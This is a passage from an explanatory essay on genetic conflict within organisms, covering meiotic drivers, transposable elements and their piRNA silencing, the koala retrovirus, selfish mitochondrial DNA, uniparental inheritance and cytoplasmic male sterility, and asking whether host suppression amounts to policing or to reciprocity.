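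The wtf genes may also do little harm to the yeast that carry them. Wang and colleagues deleted each of the 25 wtf genes in a laboratory strain and found no effect on growth, although one of their two tests could detect only large differences. Fission yeast usually reproduces asexually, and spore killing has no effect then. In Scott and West's terms, suppressing a driver that rarely harms its host brings little benefit.

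These cases weaken but do not overturn the claim that the majority of genes will always win. Scott and West allow for exceptions and predict only that the most common outcome is little distortion. Biologists can't yet say how common the exceptions are, because strong, active drivers are much easier to notice than weak or suppressed ones.

### Could genes reciprocate?

A gene under fair meiosis can reproduce only through the organism's gametes. A meiotic driver also reproduces through the gametes, but it gets into more than its fair share of them. Shared fate among the genes of a sexual organism therefore depends on meiosis staying fair, and a suppressor that restores fairness also restores shared fate.

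Most genes don't stay together for long. The two alleles at a locus go into different gametes, and in a large population their descendants seldom meet again. Two unlinked genes from the same parent stay together for another generation only half the time. That would barely sustain reciprocity under the harshest retaliation, and is too little to sustain it under tit for tat. Closely linked genes stay together long enough to sustain reciprocity under either strategy.

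Even linked genes do not reciprocate. The killer gene and the insensitive Responder on an SD chromosome help each other generation after generation, but each would act the same way whatever the other had done. They share a fate, as an organism's genes do, but on a smaller scale. Some suppressors switch on only when a distorter is present, but they respond to what is in the cell at that moment, and a distorter is not suppressed any less for distorting less.

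Suppression of drivers is therefore policing. The loss of fitness it causes falls on the whole organism, so the suppressor's own copies lose no more than the other genes in the same body. The suppressor also benefits immediately, because it gets into more offspring when the organism avoids the larger loss that the driver would have caused. The exception would be a suppressor that spread for some unrelated reason, as some of those in the Texan flies may have done, since its effect on SD would be a by-product.

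## Transposable elements and the small-RNA memory that silences them

A transposable element is a DNA sequence that can copy or move itself to new sites in the genome. It gains by adding sites, unlike a meiotic driver, which gains by taking more than its share of the gametes from one place on a chromosome. According to Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, transposable elements make up around half of the human genome.

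Retrotransposons move by copy and paste. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, and enzymes turn the RNA back into DNA and insert it elsewhere, leaving the original in place. DNA transposons move by cut and paste. An enzyme called transposase cuts the element out of one site and inserts it at another, which does not in itself add a copy. However, the P element, a DNA transposon of fruit flies, tends to insert next to sites where the cell starts copying its DNA. *Host-transposable element coexistence* (Chambeyron, Pélisson and colleagues, 2026) reports a hypothesis that the host's DNA replication then multiplies the element.

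A new insertion can break a gene, change how active a gene is or rearrange a chromosome. Biologists disagree about how much harm the average insertion does. Kofler (2019), in *Dynamics of Transposable Element Invasions with piRNA Clusters*, cites a review which argued that biologists should assume by default that it does little or no harm.

### Why sex lets harmful elements spread

Suppose each copy of an element produces u new copies per generation, and carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring than other organisms. In an asexual species, the element shares the fate of its carrier's lineage, which shrinks relative to noncarrier lineages by a factor of 1 − s every generation until the element and the lineage both disappear.

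In a sexual species, carriers of a rare element mate almost only with non-carriers, so its copies keep entering new lineages. The element spreads if (1 + u)(1 − s) is greater than 1, which is the condition for a rare meiotic driver with u in place of the driver's transmission advantage. At u = 0.1, it can spread while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 9 per cent. Unlike a driver, it can keep increasing after every organism has two copies, because it can insert at new sites. Ågren and colleagues note that full sexual reproduction isn't necessary, since even a little gene transfer between lineages can favour selfish elements.

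### From insertion to silencing

Animals silence many transposable elements with piRNAs, RNA molecules about 23 to 30 letters long that bind to proteins of the PIWI family. A piRNA guides its protein to any RNA with a complementary sequence. Chambeyron and colleagues describe how this pathway works in the germ cells of the fruit fly ovary.

1. A copy of the element lands in a piRNA cluster, a region of the genome full of fragments of earlier elements.
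2. The cell transcribes the cluster into long RNAs and cuts them into piRNAs. Some of these now match the new element. The ones that can find its messenger RNA are antisense, meaning that their sequence is complementary to it.
3. The protein Aubergine, carrying an antisense piRNA, cuts the messenger RNA of active copies. A piece of the cut RNA becomes a sense piRNA and binds to another protein, Argonaute 3, which cuts antisense transcripts and so produces more antisense piRNAs for Aubergine. This is the ping-pong cycle. Each round destroys some of the element's RNA and adds to the stock of piRNAs against it.
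4. In the nucleus, a third protein, Piwi, uses its piRNA to attach to the element's RNA while the cell is still transcribing it. Piwi then recruits proteins that pack the surrounding DNA tightly, which stops transcription.

The follicle cells around the egg have only Piwi, so they silence elements in the nucleus and have no ping-pong cycle. Their piRNAs come mainly from a single cluster called *flamenco*.

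### How long until an element hits the trap?

According to the trap model, an element multiplies until one copy happens to land in a cluster. Let p be the share of possible insertion sites that lie in clusters, and suppose that insertions land at random. The chance that the first n − 1 insertions miss and the nth one hits is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The average number of insertions up to and including the first hit is therefore

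p + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Clusters make up about 3.5 per cent of the genome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, so a transposable element needs an average of about 29 insertions to land in one. *The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level* gives 2.6 per cent for *D. simulans*, a close relative, which raises the average to about 38. The number needed varies widely by chance. In *D. melanogaster*, half of all lines of descent would have a cluster insertion by the 20th attempt, but about 36 per cent would still have none after 29.

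Protecting a whole population takes more than one cluster insertion, because each insertion starts in a single fly and silences the element only in that fly and the descendants that inherit it. If an insertion has spread to half of the chromosomes that could carry it, a quarter of the flies will still inherit no copy, and the element will remain active in them. Two such insertions at unlinked sites leave 6.25 per cent of flies unprotected, and four leave about 0.4 per cent.

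Kofler simulated this process in populations of 1,000, with clusters covering 3 per cent of the genome. In a typical set of runs, flies had an average of 3.8 cluster insertions by the time 99 per cent of them had at least one. If insertions land at random, that implies about 127 insertions per fly across the whole genome.

The simulated invasions went through three phases. Copies first multiplied rapidly. Scattered cluster insertions then held the numbers roughly steady, with occasional bursts, until one of these insertions spread to every fly and silenced the element permanently. Elements that copied themselves faster reached the second phase sooner but ended up with much the same number of copies, which depended far more on the size of the clusters.

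### The P element

In 1971 the geneticist Yuichiro Hiraizumi crossed wild fruit flies with laboratory strains and found recombination in males, which normally have none in this species. Margaret Kidwell and John Sved then independently discovered that this was part of a wider syndrome of sterility, mutation and broken chromosomes, as *Invasion of the P elements* recounts. The syndrome, hybrid dysgenesis, appeared when wild males mated with laboratory females but not in the reverse cross.

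The cause was the P element, which had swept through wild *D. melanogaster* during the twentieth century, after geneticists had founded their older laboratory strains. Wild strains had the element (P strains) and the old laboratory strains did not (M strains). Ågren and colleagues report that American populations evolved the ability to silence the element in less than 40 years.

The P element later crossed from *D. melanogaster* into *D. simulans*, where it again caused sterility. Several strains of *D. simulans* can already silence it. Such transfers are common. *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that 11 elements have invaded *D. melanogaster* in the past two centuries. In 2014 one of them was present in three places, and within two years it had spread to every population examined.

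### What mothers pass on

Daughters of a P father and an M mother are often sterile, while daughters of an M father and a P mother are fertile, even though the two can have exactly the same genes. The difference must therefore come from something the mother puts into the egg besides her genes. According to *piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline*, Brennecke, Malone and colleagues showed in 2008 that it came from piRNAs matching the P element, which P mothers supply and M mothers lack.

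*A Small RNA-Based Immune System Defends Germ Cells against Mobile Genetic Elements* describes how piRNAs inherited from the mother help to mark the clusters in the offspring for transcription and directly start the ping-pong cycle. A fly therefore inherits the record of past invasions both as DNA in the clusters and as a starting supply of RNA.

In 2011 Khurana, Wang and colleagues found that the sterile daughters gradually regain some fertility as they age, so the RNA supply is less essential than their initial sterility suggests. Chambeyron and colleagues attribute the recovery to a checkpoint that responds to DNA damage by temporarily halting germ cell development while the fly builds up its own piRNAs. Without the checkpoint, the broken DNA would make the daughters completely sterile and the P element in them would leave no descendants. Chambeyron and colleagues suggest that this tolerance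 helped the element colonize the world's fly populations within decades.

Alyson Ashe and colleagues reported in 2012 that piRNAs in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could start silencing that lasted at least 20 generations. Once established, the silencing no longer depended on the piRNAs, but it still needed small-RNA and chromatin proteins in the nucleus.

### Insertions that work outside the clusters

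The trap model is too simple in at least one respect, because an insertion elsewhere in the genome can also start silencing. Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity*, studied *Tirant*, a retrovirus-like element that invaded *D. melanogaster* in the mid-twentieth century. They crossed fly strains with a line carrying a reporter gene under *Tirant*'s control and detected silencing as a loss of the reporter's signal in the follicle cells.

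All 13 strains with *Tirant* silenced the reporter, eight of them completely. In ten strains, the ability to silence it mapped only to the X chromosome, where *flamenco* lies. Eight of these had an antisense copy of *Tirant* in *flamenco*, and the other two probably did. Most of the copies had arisen independently, which is good evidence for the trap. The position of the copy also mattered. One 86,000 letters from the start of the cluster silenced the reporter fully, while one about 400,000 letters away had hardly any effect.

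In the other three strains, some or all of the silencing came from *Tirant* copies at the ends of ordinary host genes. When the researchers put one such gene, together with its *Tirant* copy, into flies that had no piRNAs against the element, it silenced the reporter completely. When they added a signal that ended transcription before the *Tirant* sequence, silencing disappeared. So the cell needs to transcribe the antisense copy, but the copy doesn't have to be in a cluster. The trap may therefore cover a larger share of the genome than p, and the estimate of 1/p insertions may be too high.

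Other findings are harder to fit into the model. According to *The composition of piRNA clusters in Drosophila melanogaster deviates from expectations*, deleting three major germline clusters did not reactivate transposable elements. In a laboratory invasion described in *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, the ping-pong cycle against the P element started in two fly populations but not in a third.

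An invasion might also stop without piRNAs. Most P elements have lost the part that encodes transposase and move only by using the enzyme from intact copies. *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions* proposes that such defective copies can halt an invasion. They would be cheating the intact P elements, which are themselves cheaters in the genome, by using their transposase without contributing any.

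### The koala retrovirus

The retrovirus KoRV-A is now entering the inherited genome of koalas. It still spreads between animals as an infection, but some koalas also inherit copies of it in their DNA. South of the Brisbane River, koalas mostly cut the virus's RNA into sense piRNAs. This destroys some of the RNA, but these piRNAs have the same sequence as the virus's RNA, so they cannot guide proteins to it.

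*Evolution of KoRV-A transcriptional silencing in wild koalas* (Yu et al., 2025) reports a group of koalas north of the river that also makes antisense piRNAs and suppresses the virus's transcription. These koalas share a copy of the virus at the end of a host gene, MAP4K4. Their cells transcribe the gene and the virus copy together and turn the resulting RNA into antisense piRNAs, much as flies do with *Tirant*.

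In *Adaptive evolution of koala retrovirus transcription silencing*, an editorial about this work, Chappell, Blyton and colleagues (2025) report that 25 of 83 northern koalas had the insertion. In a comparison of six males, it was associated with a tenfold reduction in viral transcription in the testes. Northern koalas also had 20 per cent fewer virus insertions than southern ones. Chappell and colleagues take these results as strong signs that selection is spreading the insertion, and Yu et al. speculate that every koala will eventually have it. However, six males are a small sample, and the two populations could differ in insertion numbers for other reasons.

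Neumann, Tarlinton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-generational koala pedigree analysis reveals rapid changes in heritable provirus load*, found 15 KoRV insertions in 46 zoo koala offspring that neither parent carried, or about one new insertion for every three births. Selection also removes some copies directly. Four koalas had an insertion in a cancer-related gene, BCL2L1, and all four died of leukaemia; none of the living koalas has it. The living zoo population had lost 714 insertions of KoRV and related viruses, but most of these had each been found in only one animal, so chance could account for many of the losses.

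### Does this memory make the relation reciprocal?

The piRNA pathway has something like the memory and conditional response that reciprocity requires. piRNA clusters hold sequences from past invaders, and the ping-pong cycle produces more piRNAs when an element makes more RNA.

However, an element cannot avoid silencing by doing less harm. A piRNA recognizes a sequence, and a copy that has never moved can have the same sequence as one that has moved many times. The clusters record which elements invaded, but not how much harm each did. In Kofler's simulations, an element that copies itself slowly is silenced later but accumulates no more copies in the end. Once a cluster insertion has reached every fly, silencing is permanent whatever the element does. The silenced copies gradually decay by mutation, and *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza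 and colleagues, 2025) describes moving to a new host species as the way an element escapes this decay. This selects for the ability to move between species rather than for restraint.

Silencing is therefore a form of policing, like the suppression of meiotic drivers. An insertion that triggers silencing protects its carrier's germ cells, so the carrier has more offspring and the insertion spreads. In Kofler's simulations, the insertion had no such advantage when the element was harmless. The benefit also has to exceed the harm from silencing, which can accidentally spread into neighbouring host genes.

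Unusually, the policing part is itself a copy of the element. Silencing stops this copy, like the others, from multiplying, so it has come to share the fate of the ordinary genes around it.

Elements can also benefit from being policed. Chambeyron and colleagues point out that silencing limits the damage an invading element does, which weakens selection against its carriers and may help the invasion succeed. Species with piRNAs tend to have more families of elements, with fewer copies of each. But an element gets this benefit whether or not it has limited its own copying.

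Some elements limit their own movement. The P element in fruit flies makes working transposase mostly in germ cells. Body cells process its RNA differently, producing a shortened protein that represses the element. Moving around in a muscle cell could harm the fly without adding any copies to its offspring, so selection on the element alone can explain this limit.

### Elements that hosts have put to use

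The strongest case for an exchange comes from elements that now benefit their hosts. UMass' *New York Times* item quotes William Theurkauf, one of the koala researchers, as saying that a gene essential for the placenta came from the shell of a virus. In *Paramecium* and *Tetrahymena*, single-celled organisms with two kinds of nucleus, small RNAs guide enzymes that cut transposable elements out of the working nucleus, while the germline nucleus keeps them. These enzymes are descended from the transposase of an element called PiggyBac.

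These former transposable elements are easy to explain without reciprocity. The placenta gene and the PiggyBac enzymes now spread as other genes do, by helping the organism reproduce. The organism still suppresses related elements that do nothing useful just as strongly.

Elements that are still active make a better counterexample, because the same insertion can benefit both the element and its host. Fruit flies lack telomerase, the enzyme that maintains chromosome ends in most animals. Instead, retrotransposons such as HeT-A and TART insert copies of themselves at the ends, replacing the DNA lost there. This keeps the fly's chromosomes intact and gives the element a new copy where it does little damage.

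Shared fate is enough to explain this mutual benefit, though it could easily be mistaken for reciprocity. If the elements stopped extending the chromosomes, the fly's descendants would lose the ends of their chromosomes and leave fewer offspring, and the elements in those descendants would be lost with them, even if the fly did not retaliate. Reciprocity would require the fly to adjust how strictly it silenced the elements according to how well they had maintained its chromosomes.

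## Mitochondria, the nucleus and inheritance from one parent

Meiotic drivers and transposable elements are located among the nuclear genes they exploit, but mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, still have a small genome of their own, mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA). An animal's mtDNA usually encodes 13 proteins, all of which help to produce energy, and 24 RNA molecules (Klucnika and Ma, 2019, *A battle for transmission*). Nuclear genes encode most of the other proteins that mitochondria need, so a mitochondrion can no longer live outside a cell.

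Mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) can gain at the cell's expense. Most animal cells contain hundreds or thousands of copies of it. Some copies replicate more often than others, and cell division distributes them at random, without the equal chance of transmission that meiosis normally gives the two copies of a nuclear gene. Haig (2016) points out that a mutation making one copy 10 per cent more efficient would barely improve the cell, whereas a copy that replicates 10 per cent faster will steadily become more common in the cell's descendants, even if it harms them.

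Unlike most nuclear genes, mitochondria in most animals and plants pass only through the mother. Because of this uniparental inheritance, the mitochondria in a son have no descendants.

### Why two parents are worse than one

Suppose a harmful variant of mtDNA replicates so fast that it takes over any cell it enters, and that it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction s. While the variant is rare, a carrier's partner usually doesn't have it. Couples in a population of constant size have two offspring on average, so a couple with one carrier has an average of 2(1 − s).

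If both parents pass on mitochondria, all of a carrier's offspring inherit the variant. Each carrier then leaves 2(1 − s) new carriers, so the variant spreads whenever s is less than one half. If only mothers pass them on, female carriers leave 2(1 − s) new carriers and male carriers leave none. The average is 1 − s, so the variant declines even if it does little harm. At s = 0.3, the number of carriers grows about 29-fold over ten generations under biparental inheritance, but falls to about 3% of its starting value under maternal inheritance.

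Uniparental inheritance confines the variant to its own maternal line, much as asexual reproduction confines a transposable element. The variant can still take over the cells of that line.

### Could a gene for uniparental inheritance spread?

An advantage to the population does not explain how the first gene for uniparental inheritance became common. Laurence Hurst and William Hamilton proposed an answer in *Cytoplasmic Fusion and the Nature of Sexes* (1992). As Hurst recalls in *Sex, Sexes and Selfish Elements*, the argument began with the idea that biparental inheritance allows the spread of mitochondria or chloroplasts that attack those from the other parent. Selection then favours a nuclear gene that enforces uniparental inheritance. This in turn favours gametes that choose their partners, which leads to mating types, classes of gametes that can fuse only with a different class. Hurst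 found support in fungi and single-celled ciliates that mate without mixing their cytoplasm, since these often have many mating types instead of two.

Hadjivasiliou, Lane and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of mitochondrial inheritance in the evolution of binary mating types*, object that earlier models of this kind gave biparental inheritance a fixed fitness penalty, so a cell with one bad mitochondrion suffered as much as a cell full of them. Their model tracks the M mitochondria in each cell, and each normal one mutates with probability μ per generation. The first few mutants do little harm, and further ones do progressively more. Cells then divide into gametes, which receive mitochondria at random and fuse in pairs.

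All gametes start with an allele, a, that lets both partners' mitochondria survive. A rare allele, A, is then introduced that excludes the mitochondria of an a partner. When two A gametes meet, both pass on their mitochondria.

At first, A reduces its carriers' fitness. Uniparental inheritance makes cells differ more in how many mutant mitochondria they carry, and because each additional mutant does more harm than the last, cells with many mutants lose more fitness than the others gain. After about five generations, however, selection has removed many of these cells, and A has become associated with fewer mutant mitochondria.

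The *A* allele then usually stalls at 10 to 20 per cent of gametes when μ = 0.01. At those frequencies, 18 to 32 per cent of matings are uniparental. *A* stalls because of what Hadjivasiliou and colleagues call leakage. When an *A* gamete fuses with an *a* gamete, the resulting cell inherits clean mitochondria from the *A* gamete, but half of the gametes it later produces carry *a*. These gametes take the clean mitochondria into biparental matings. As *A* becomes more common, *a* gametes benefit more often, until they do as well as *A* gametes.

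A reaches a higher level when the mutants have a replication advantage. It can make uniparental inheritance universal only if two mating types already exist and A is tightly linked to one of them. The mutants' replication advantage must also be large enough, or the mutation rate must be high and the mitochondria numerous (for example, μ = 0.1 and M = 100). A also does not reduce a larger number of mating types to two. So the model supports the first half of Hurst and Hamilton's argument, that selfish mitochondria favour uniparental inheritance, but not the second half, that uniparental inheritance produced the mating types.

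It is doubtful that real organisms meet these conditions. Christie, Schaerf and Beekman (2015), in *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*, calculate that the selfish-conflict version needs a mutation rate of 1 per cent per generation and at least 50 mitochondria per cell. The only mutation they know of with such a high rate is the "petite" mutation of baker's yeast. But yeast, like most living species with gametes of equal size, has fewer than 20 mitochondria when its gametes fuse. Hadjivasiliou and colleagues mention an amoeba with as many as 300,000. Nobody knows how many mitochondria were in the early cells where uniparental inheritance evolved.

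### Explanations without selfish mitochondria

Uniparental inheritance might have evolved for reasons that have little to do with conflict, such as helping selection remove harmful mutations that don't make mitochondria replicate faster. Hadjivasiliou and colleagues test this in the basic version of their model, where leakage also limits the spread of A. Christie and Beekman (2016), in *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes*, find that uniparental inheritance also helps beneficial mutations accumulate. These effects help explain why maternal lines with clean mitochondria would prosper once uniparental inheritance exists, but it would still be difficult to establish.

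Another explanation is that uniparental inheritance helps to keep together well-matched mitochondrial and nuclear genes, whose proteins work together to produce energy. When Hadjivasiliou and colleagues modelled this, A again spread only part of the way. Mutations in either genome can restore a match as well as destroy one, so uniparental inheritance has less damage to remove.

Christie and colleagues propose instead that mixing two kinds of mitochondria in one cell, a condition called heteroplasmy, is harmful even when both kinds are normal. Their evidence is an experiment on mice that carried two healthy types of mtDNA. These mice were less active, ate less, and had a stronger stress response and impaired cognition, while mice with either type alone were normal.

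In their model, this makes biparental inheritance worse as uniparental inheritance spreads, the opposite of what happens with leakage. Some uniparental lines come to contain only the original mitochondria and others only a mutant type. When gametes from these different lines meet in a biparental mating, the resulting cell has a highly mixed set of mitochondria, which harms it. With mutations that are harmless except in mixtures, uniparental inheritance replaced biparental inheritance at every mutation rate, number of mitochondria and level of harm from mixing that they tried. It failed to do so only in some cases where the mutations were also strongly harmful or beneficial in themselves.

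The model's weak point is the cost of mixing. It assumes that a single new mutation makes two types of mtDNA different enough to cause trouble, but the mice combined mtDNA from separate lineages. Klucnika and Ma report that low-level heteroplasmy is widespread in the tissues of healthy people. That doesn't refute the model, because a very small cost is enough for it to work, but it shows that the mouse experiment can't be used to measure the harm done by new mutations.

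Some species inherit mitochondria from both parents, and the evidence that they keep the two types apart is mixed. Baker's yeast does inherit both types, but repeated cell division separates them, usually within 20 generations. Male mussels also inherit both, and Christie and colleagues say the two types stay in different tissues. However, Klucnika and Ma report that males of more than 100 species of bivalves, the group that includes mussels, have mixed mitochondria in their body tissues.

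The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* normally inherits its mitochondria from one mating type and its chloroplasts from the other. Ågren and colleagues suggest that each organelle may have become selfish separately and provoked its own form of suppression. Christie and colleagues argue that if inheritance from one parent serves only to avoid mixing two parents' versions of the same organelle, it shouldn't matter which parent supplies which organelle. The alga's inheritance pattern fits both explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

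Species differ greatly in how they exclude one parent's mitochondria. Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017), in *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, infer that uniparental inheritance evolved several times and that selection on it has shifted repeatedly. They attribute the variety of mechanisms to conflict between paternal nuclear genes, which act while sperm form, and maternal ones, which act at or after fertilization. If uniparental inheritance did evolve several times, it may have had more than one original cause.

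### The mitochondrial bottleneck

Even when mitochondria come from only one parent, an egg can inherit a mixture of normal and mutant mtDNA, because mutations arise in the mother's mtDNA. In many animals, the number of mtDNA copies falls sharply in the cells that will give rise to eggs. The copies that pass through this bottleneck are a small random sample, so some eggs receive many more mutant copies than others.

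Let p be the share of mutant copies in the mother and N the number of copies drawn independently. The number of mutants in the sample has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of their share:

p(1 − p)/N.

At p = 0.5 and N = 20, the variance is 0.25/20 = 0.0125, and the standard deviation is about 0.11. Most eggs therefore have between 39 and 61 per cent mutants, but about 4 per cent of eggs have at most 25 per cent or at least 75 per cent. With N = 1,000, the standard deviation is only 0.016, and almost every egg has nearly the same percentage of mutants as the mother.

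Selection among offspring can work only on differences between them. Suppose that an offspring's fitness is 1 − p², where p is its share of mutants, so that harm accelerates as that share rises. One round of selection reduces the average share of mutants from 50 to 48.3 per cent with N = 20, but only to 49.97 per cent with N = 1,000. A narrow bottleneck makes selection about 50 times as effective in this example, although at first it slightly lowers the average fitness of the offspring. The differences also build up over generations. After ten generations of sampling at N = 20, without selection, the standard deviation in the share of mutants between maternal lines would be 0.32.

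A bottleneck does not guarantee that normal mtDNA will displace a harmful mutant. In the example with N = 20, a mutant that replicated about 7 per cent faster than normal mtDNA over each generation would make up for its losses.

A human egg contains an average of 1.22 million copies of mtDNA, while the early germ cells from which eggs develop contain about 1,425 each. Klucnika and Ma estimate that each mitochondrion in these germ cells has about five copies. If the five always stay together, N is about 285, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03 at p = 0.5. Unequal replication could make the effective N even smaller. A whole body also goes through a bottleneck because it starts from a single cell, and this has a similar effect on differences among cells.

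Cells can also select among their own mitochondria. In developing fly eggs, defective mtDNA replicates less than functional mtDNA. In one line of mice, a harmful mtDNA mutation disappeared within a few generations, but another, which damages muscle and heart, persisted.

### Selfish mitochondrial DNA in flies

In *Selfish drive can trump function when animal mitochondrial genomes compete*, Ma and O'Farrell (2016) made flies with two kinds of mtDNA by injecting cytoplasm from one embryo into another. One kind had a mutation that disabled an essential energy-producing enzyme at 29°C. In earlier experiments, this defective genome declined at that temperature when paired with a closely related normal one, as expected under purifying selection.

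Ma and O'Farrell paired the defective genome with a functional but more distantly related genome from the same species. This time the defective genome rose from around 20 per cent to 90 per cent of the mtDNA within four generations. At 29°C the population grew while enough of the functional genome remained to support it, and died out when that genome disappeared.

One of five lines survived, and its flies had a recombinant genome that combined the working enzyme gene with the defective genome's non-coding region, which includes the sites where mtDNA replication starts. The recombinant then became the most common genome. This is strong evidence that the advantage lies in the non-coding region and comes from replication, though Ma and O'Farrell did not identify the mechanism.

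In another experiment, they paired the defective genome with mtDNA from *Drosophila yakuba*, a species that separated from *D. melanogaster* about ten million years ago. At 29°C, the foreign mtDNA remained at around 4 per cent for more than 30 generations, because the flies needed its working enzyme. At a lower temperature, the flies did not need the enzyme, and the foreign mtDNA vanished within two generations. Yet flies with only *D. yakuba* mtDNA were as healthy as ordinary flies, so its weakness was in competing with other mtDNA.

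Nuclear genes can change the result. *A Genome-wide Screen Reveals that Reducing Mitochondrial DNA Polymerase Can Promote Elimination* describes flies in which the functional genome had fallen to about 10 per cent. Removing one of the two copies of a nuclear gene for the enzyme that replicates mtDNA reversed the decline, and the functional genome reached 100 per cent five generations later.

These experiments mixed genomes that uniparental inheritance normally keeps apart. They show that such mixing can do serious harm, which supports the view that uniparental inheritance is a defence. They are weaker evidence about how often selfish variants arise within a single maternal line.

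### Deletions that persist in worms

Evidence from single lines comes mainly from the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A deletion called uaDf5 removes all or part of 11 mitochondrial genes. Klucnika and Ma report that about 60 per cent of the mtDNA in affected worms carries the deletion, and that no line lost either the deletion or the normal genome in over 100 generations.

The effects of uaDf5 are easy to miss in the laboratory because populations of carriers grow at about the normal rate. But *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance* found that carriers lay eggs and defecate more slowly, and that their sperm move more slowly. Egg-laying and defecation slowed further as the share of mtDNA with the deletion rose. Carriers can have twice the normal number of mtDNA copies, which may compensate for the missing genes.

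That compensation may also help the deletion persist. *Regulation of defective mitochondrial DNA accumulation and transmission in C. elegans* attributes part of its persistence to a stress response that protects the worm from damaged mitochondria. Cells activate this response when mitochondrial proteins misfold. In worms without it, uaDf5 falls to a lower level but doesn't disappear.

*Friend turned foe*, from 2024, reports a larger loss of fitness from a deletion called meuDf1, which arose spontaneously in a laboratory population and reached 81.7 per cent of the mtDNA. Carriers had 35 per cent more mtDNA than normal worms, but their composite fitness was 40 per cent lower. If that loss applied in every generation, the ratio of carriers to normal worms would fall to 0.6 per cent of its initial value in ten generations.

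A selfish mitochondrial deletion can last when its carriers do not have to outbreed healthier worms. In *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024), researchers founded each generation from a single worm. This bottleneck nearly eliminated selection between worms, so a selfish deletion stayed above 80 per cent for more than 250 generations. The deletion also acquired further mutations.

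Wild animals carry selfish deletions too. One makes up about 80 per cent of the mtDNA in a strain of the fly *Drosophila subobscura*, and another occurs in *Caenorhabditis briggsae* worms from several regions. Klucnika and Ma caution that biologists can detect a selfish genome in nature only if it does visible harm, so harmless variants that replicate faster may go unnoticed.

### Male-sterile plants

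Inheriting mitochondria only from the mother creates a new conflict over male reproduction. In plants whose flowers produce both seeds and pollen, mitochondria usually pass only through the seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production will therefore spread if it increases seed production even slightly, for instance by freeing resources for seeds. Biologists call this loss of pollen production cytoplasmic male sterility.

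The plant's nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen. In an outcrossing population of ordinary plants, the two routes give equal numbers of successful gene copies on average, say one each. If a male-sterile plant produces 20 per cent more seeds, its mitochondria leave 1.2 copies instead of 1, while its nuclear genes leave 1.2 instead of 2. Sterility benefits the nuclear genes only if it more than doubles seed production. Below that point, selection favours a nuclear "restorer" gene that makes the plant fertile again, provided restoration does little harm.

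Restorers can hide the conflict. Ågren and colleagues cite the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*. Biologists rarely find male-sterile plants in its natural populations, but when researchers cross it with a related species, *M. nasutus*, some second-generation hybrids inherit the sterilizing mitochondria without the restorer. These plants have deformed anthers and no working pollen.

Microbes inherited through the mother create the same kind of conflict in insects. The bacterium *Wolbachia* kills male eggs of the Great Eggfly butterfly and can reduce males to a few per cent of the population. A nuclear gene that restored male survival spread within a few generations.

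### How common is the mother's curse?

A mutation in an animal's mitochondria can harm males without benefiting the mitochondria. If the mutation damages sperm but has no effect on females, selection on mitochondria cannot remove it, and it may become common by chance. If it damages sperm but slightly benefits females, selection will spread it. Both cases are called the mother's curse.

Biologists disagree about how important mitochondrial mutations that harm males but not females are in animals. Klucnika and Ma argue that such mutations can reach high frequencies, and they cite several recent cases in fruit flies and one in a human population in Canada. Ågren and colleagues say that animal mitochondria seem to cause no major conflicts, possibly because their genomes have become so small. These genomes encode only 13 proteins, all involved in energy production, so there may be few ways to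 harm males without also harming females.

The known cases show that the mother's curse occurs, but they are too few to show how often. The small mitochondrial genome of animals is a plausible reason to expect it less often in them than in plants. However, nuclear genes pass through males as well as females, so selection can favour nuclear genes that suppress a mitochondrial mutation harmful to males. As in the monkeyflowers, this suppression could hide past conflict until someone crosses distant populations.

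### Shared fate through the female line

Under maternal inheritance, a mitochondrion can reproduce only through the organism's daughters, apart from rare leaks through sperm. It cannot move into other maternal lines, but it can still increase its share of the mtDNA in its own. Its fate is therefore closely tied to that of the females in its line, and much less to that of the other mitochondria in the same cell.

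The mitochondria in one maternal line stay together from generation to generation, but they stay with any particular nuclear gene only as briefly as two unlinked genes stay with each other. Long association among mitochondria has not produced reciprocity. In the flies and worms, a fast replicator keeps replicating regardless of what the mitochondria around it do.

Uniparental inheritance doesn't depend on past behavior either, since it excludes the father's mitochondria whether or not they are harmful. Cells do respond to performance when they replicate functional mtDNA more than defective mtDNA, but this is closer to partner choice than to reciprocity, because a defective genome can't regain its share of replication by working better. In Ma and O'Farrell's flies, the defective genome's replication advantage was strong enough to overcome the cell's bias toward functional mtDNA.

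The nuclear gene that excludes a partner's mitochondria loses fitness at first but gains later, when its descendants have cleaner mitochondria. Some gametes without the gene also benefit, but the excluded mitochondria provide no benefit in return. Hadjivasiliou and colleagues found that a gene that destroyed its own gamete's mitochondria would not usually spread, because it could never keep the clean mitochondria it helped to produce. Exclusion is policing if it evolved partly because of selfish mitochondria. If Christie and colleagues are right that it evolved only to avoid mixtures of mitochondria, the suppression of selfish mitochondria was a by-product. Restorer genes are a clearer case of policing, because they act directly against a mitochondrial gene that benefits from male sterility, and they gain through the pollen they restore.

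## The single-cell bottleneck and what happens without it

Most animals and plants begin life as a single cell, usually a fertilized egg. Biologists call this stage the unicellular, or single-cell, bottleneck. The egg and sperm fuse before the first division, so every later cell gets the same two copies of each nuclear gene. Relatedness among the body's cells therefore starts at 1. Unlike nuclear genes, mitochondrial DNA is passed on in many copies by the egg.

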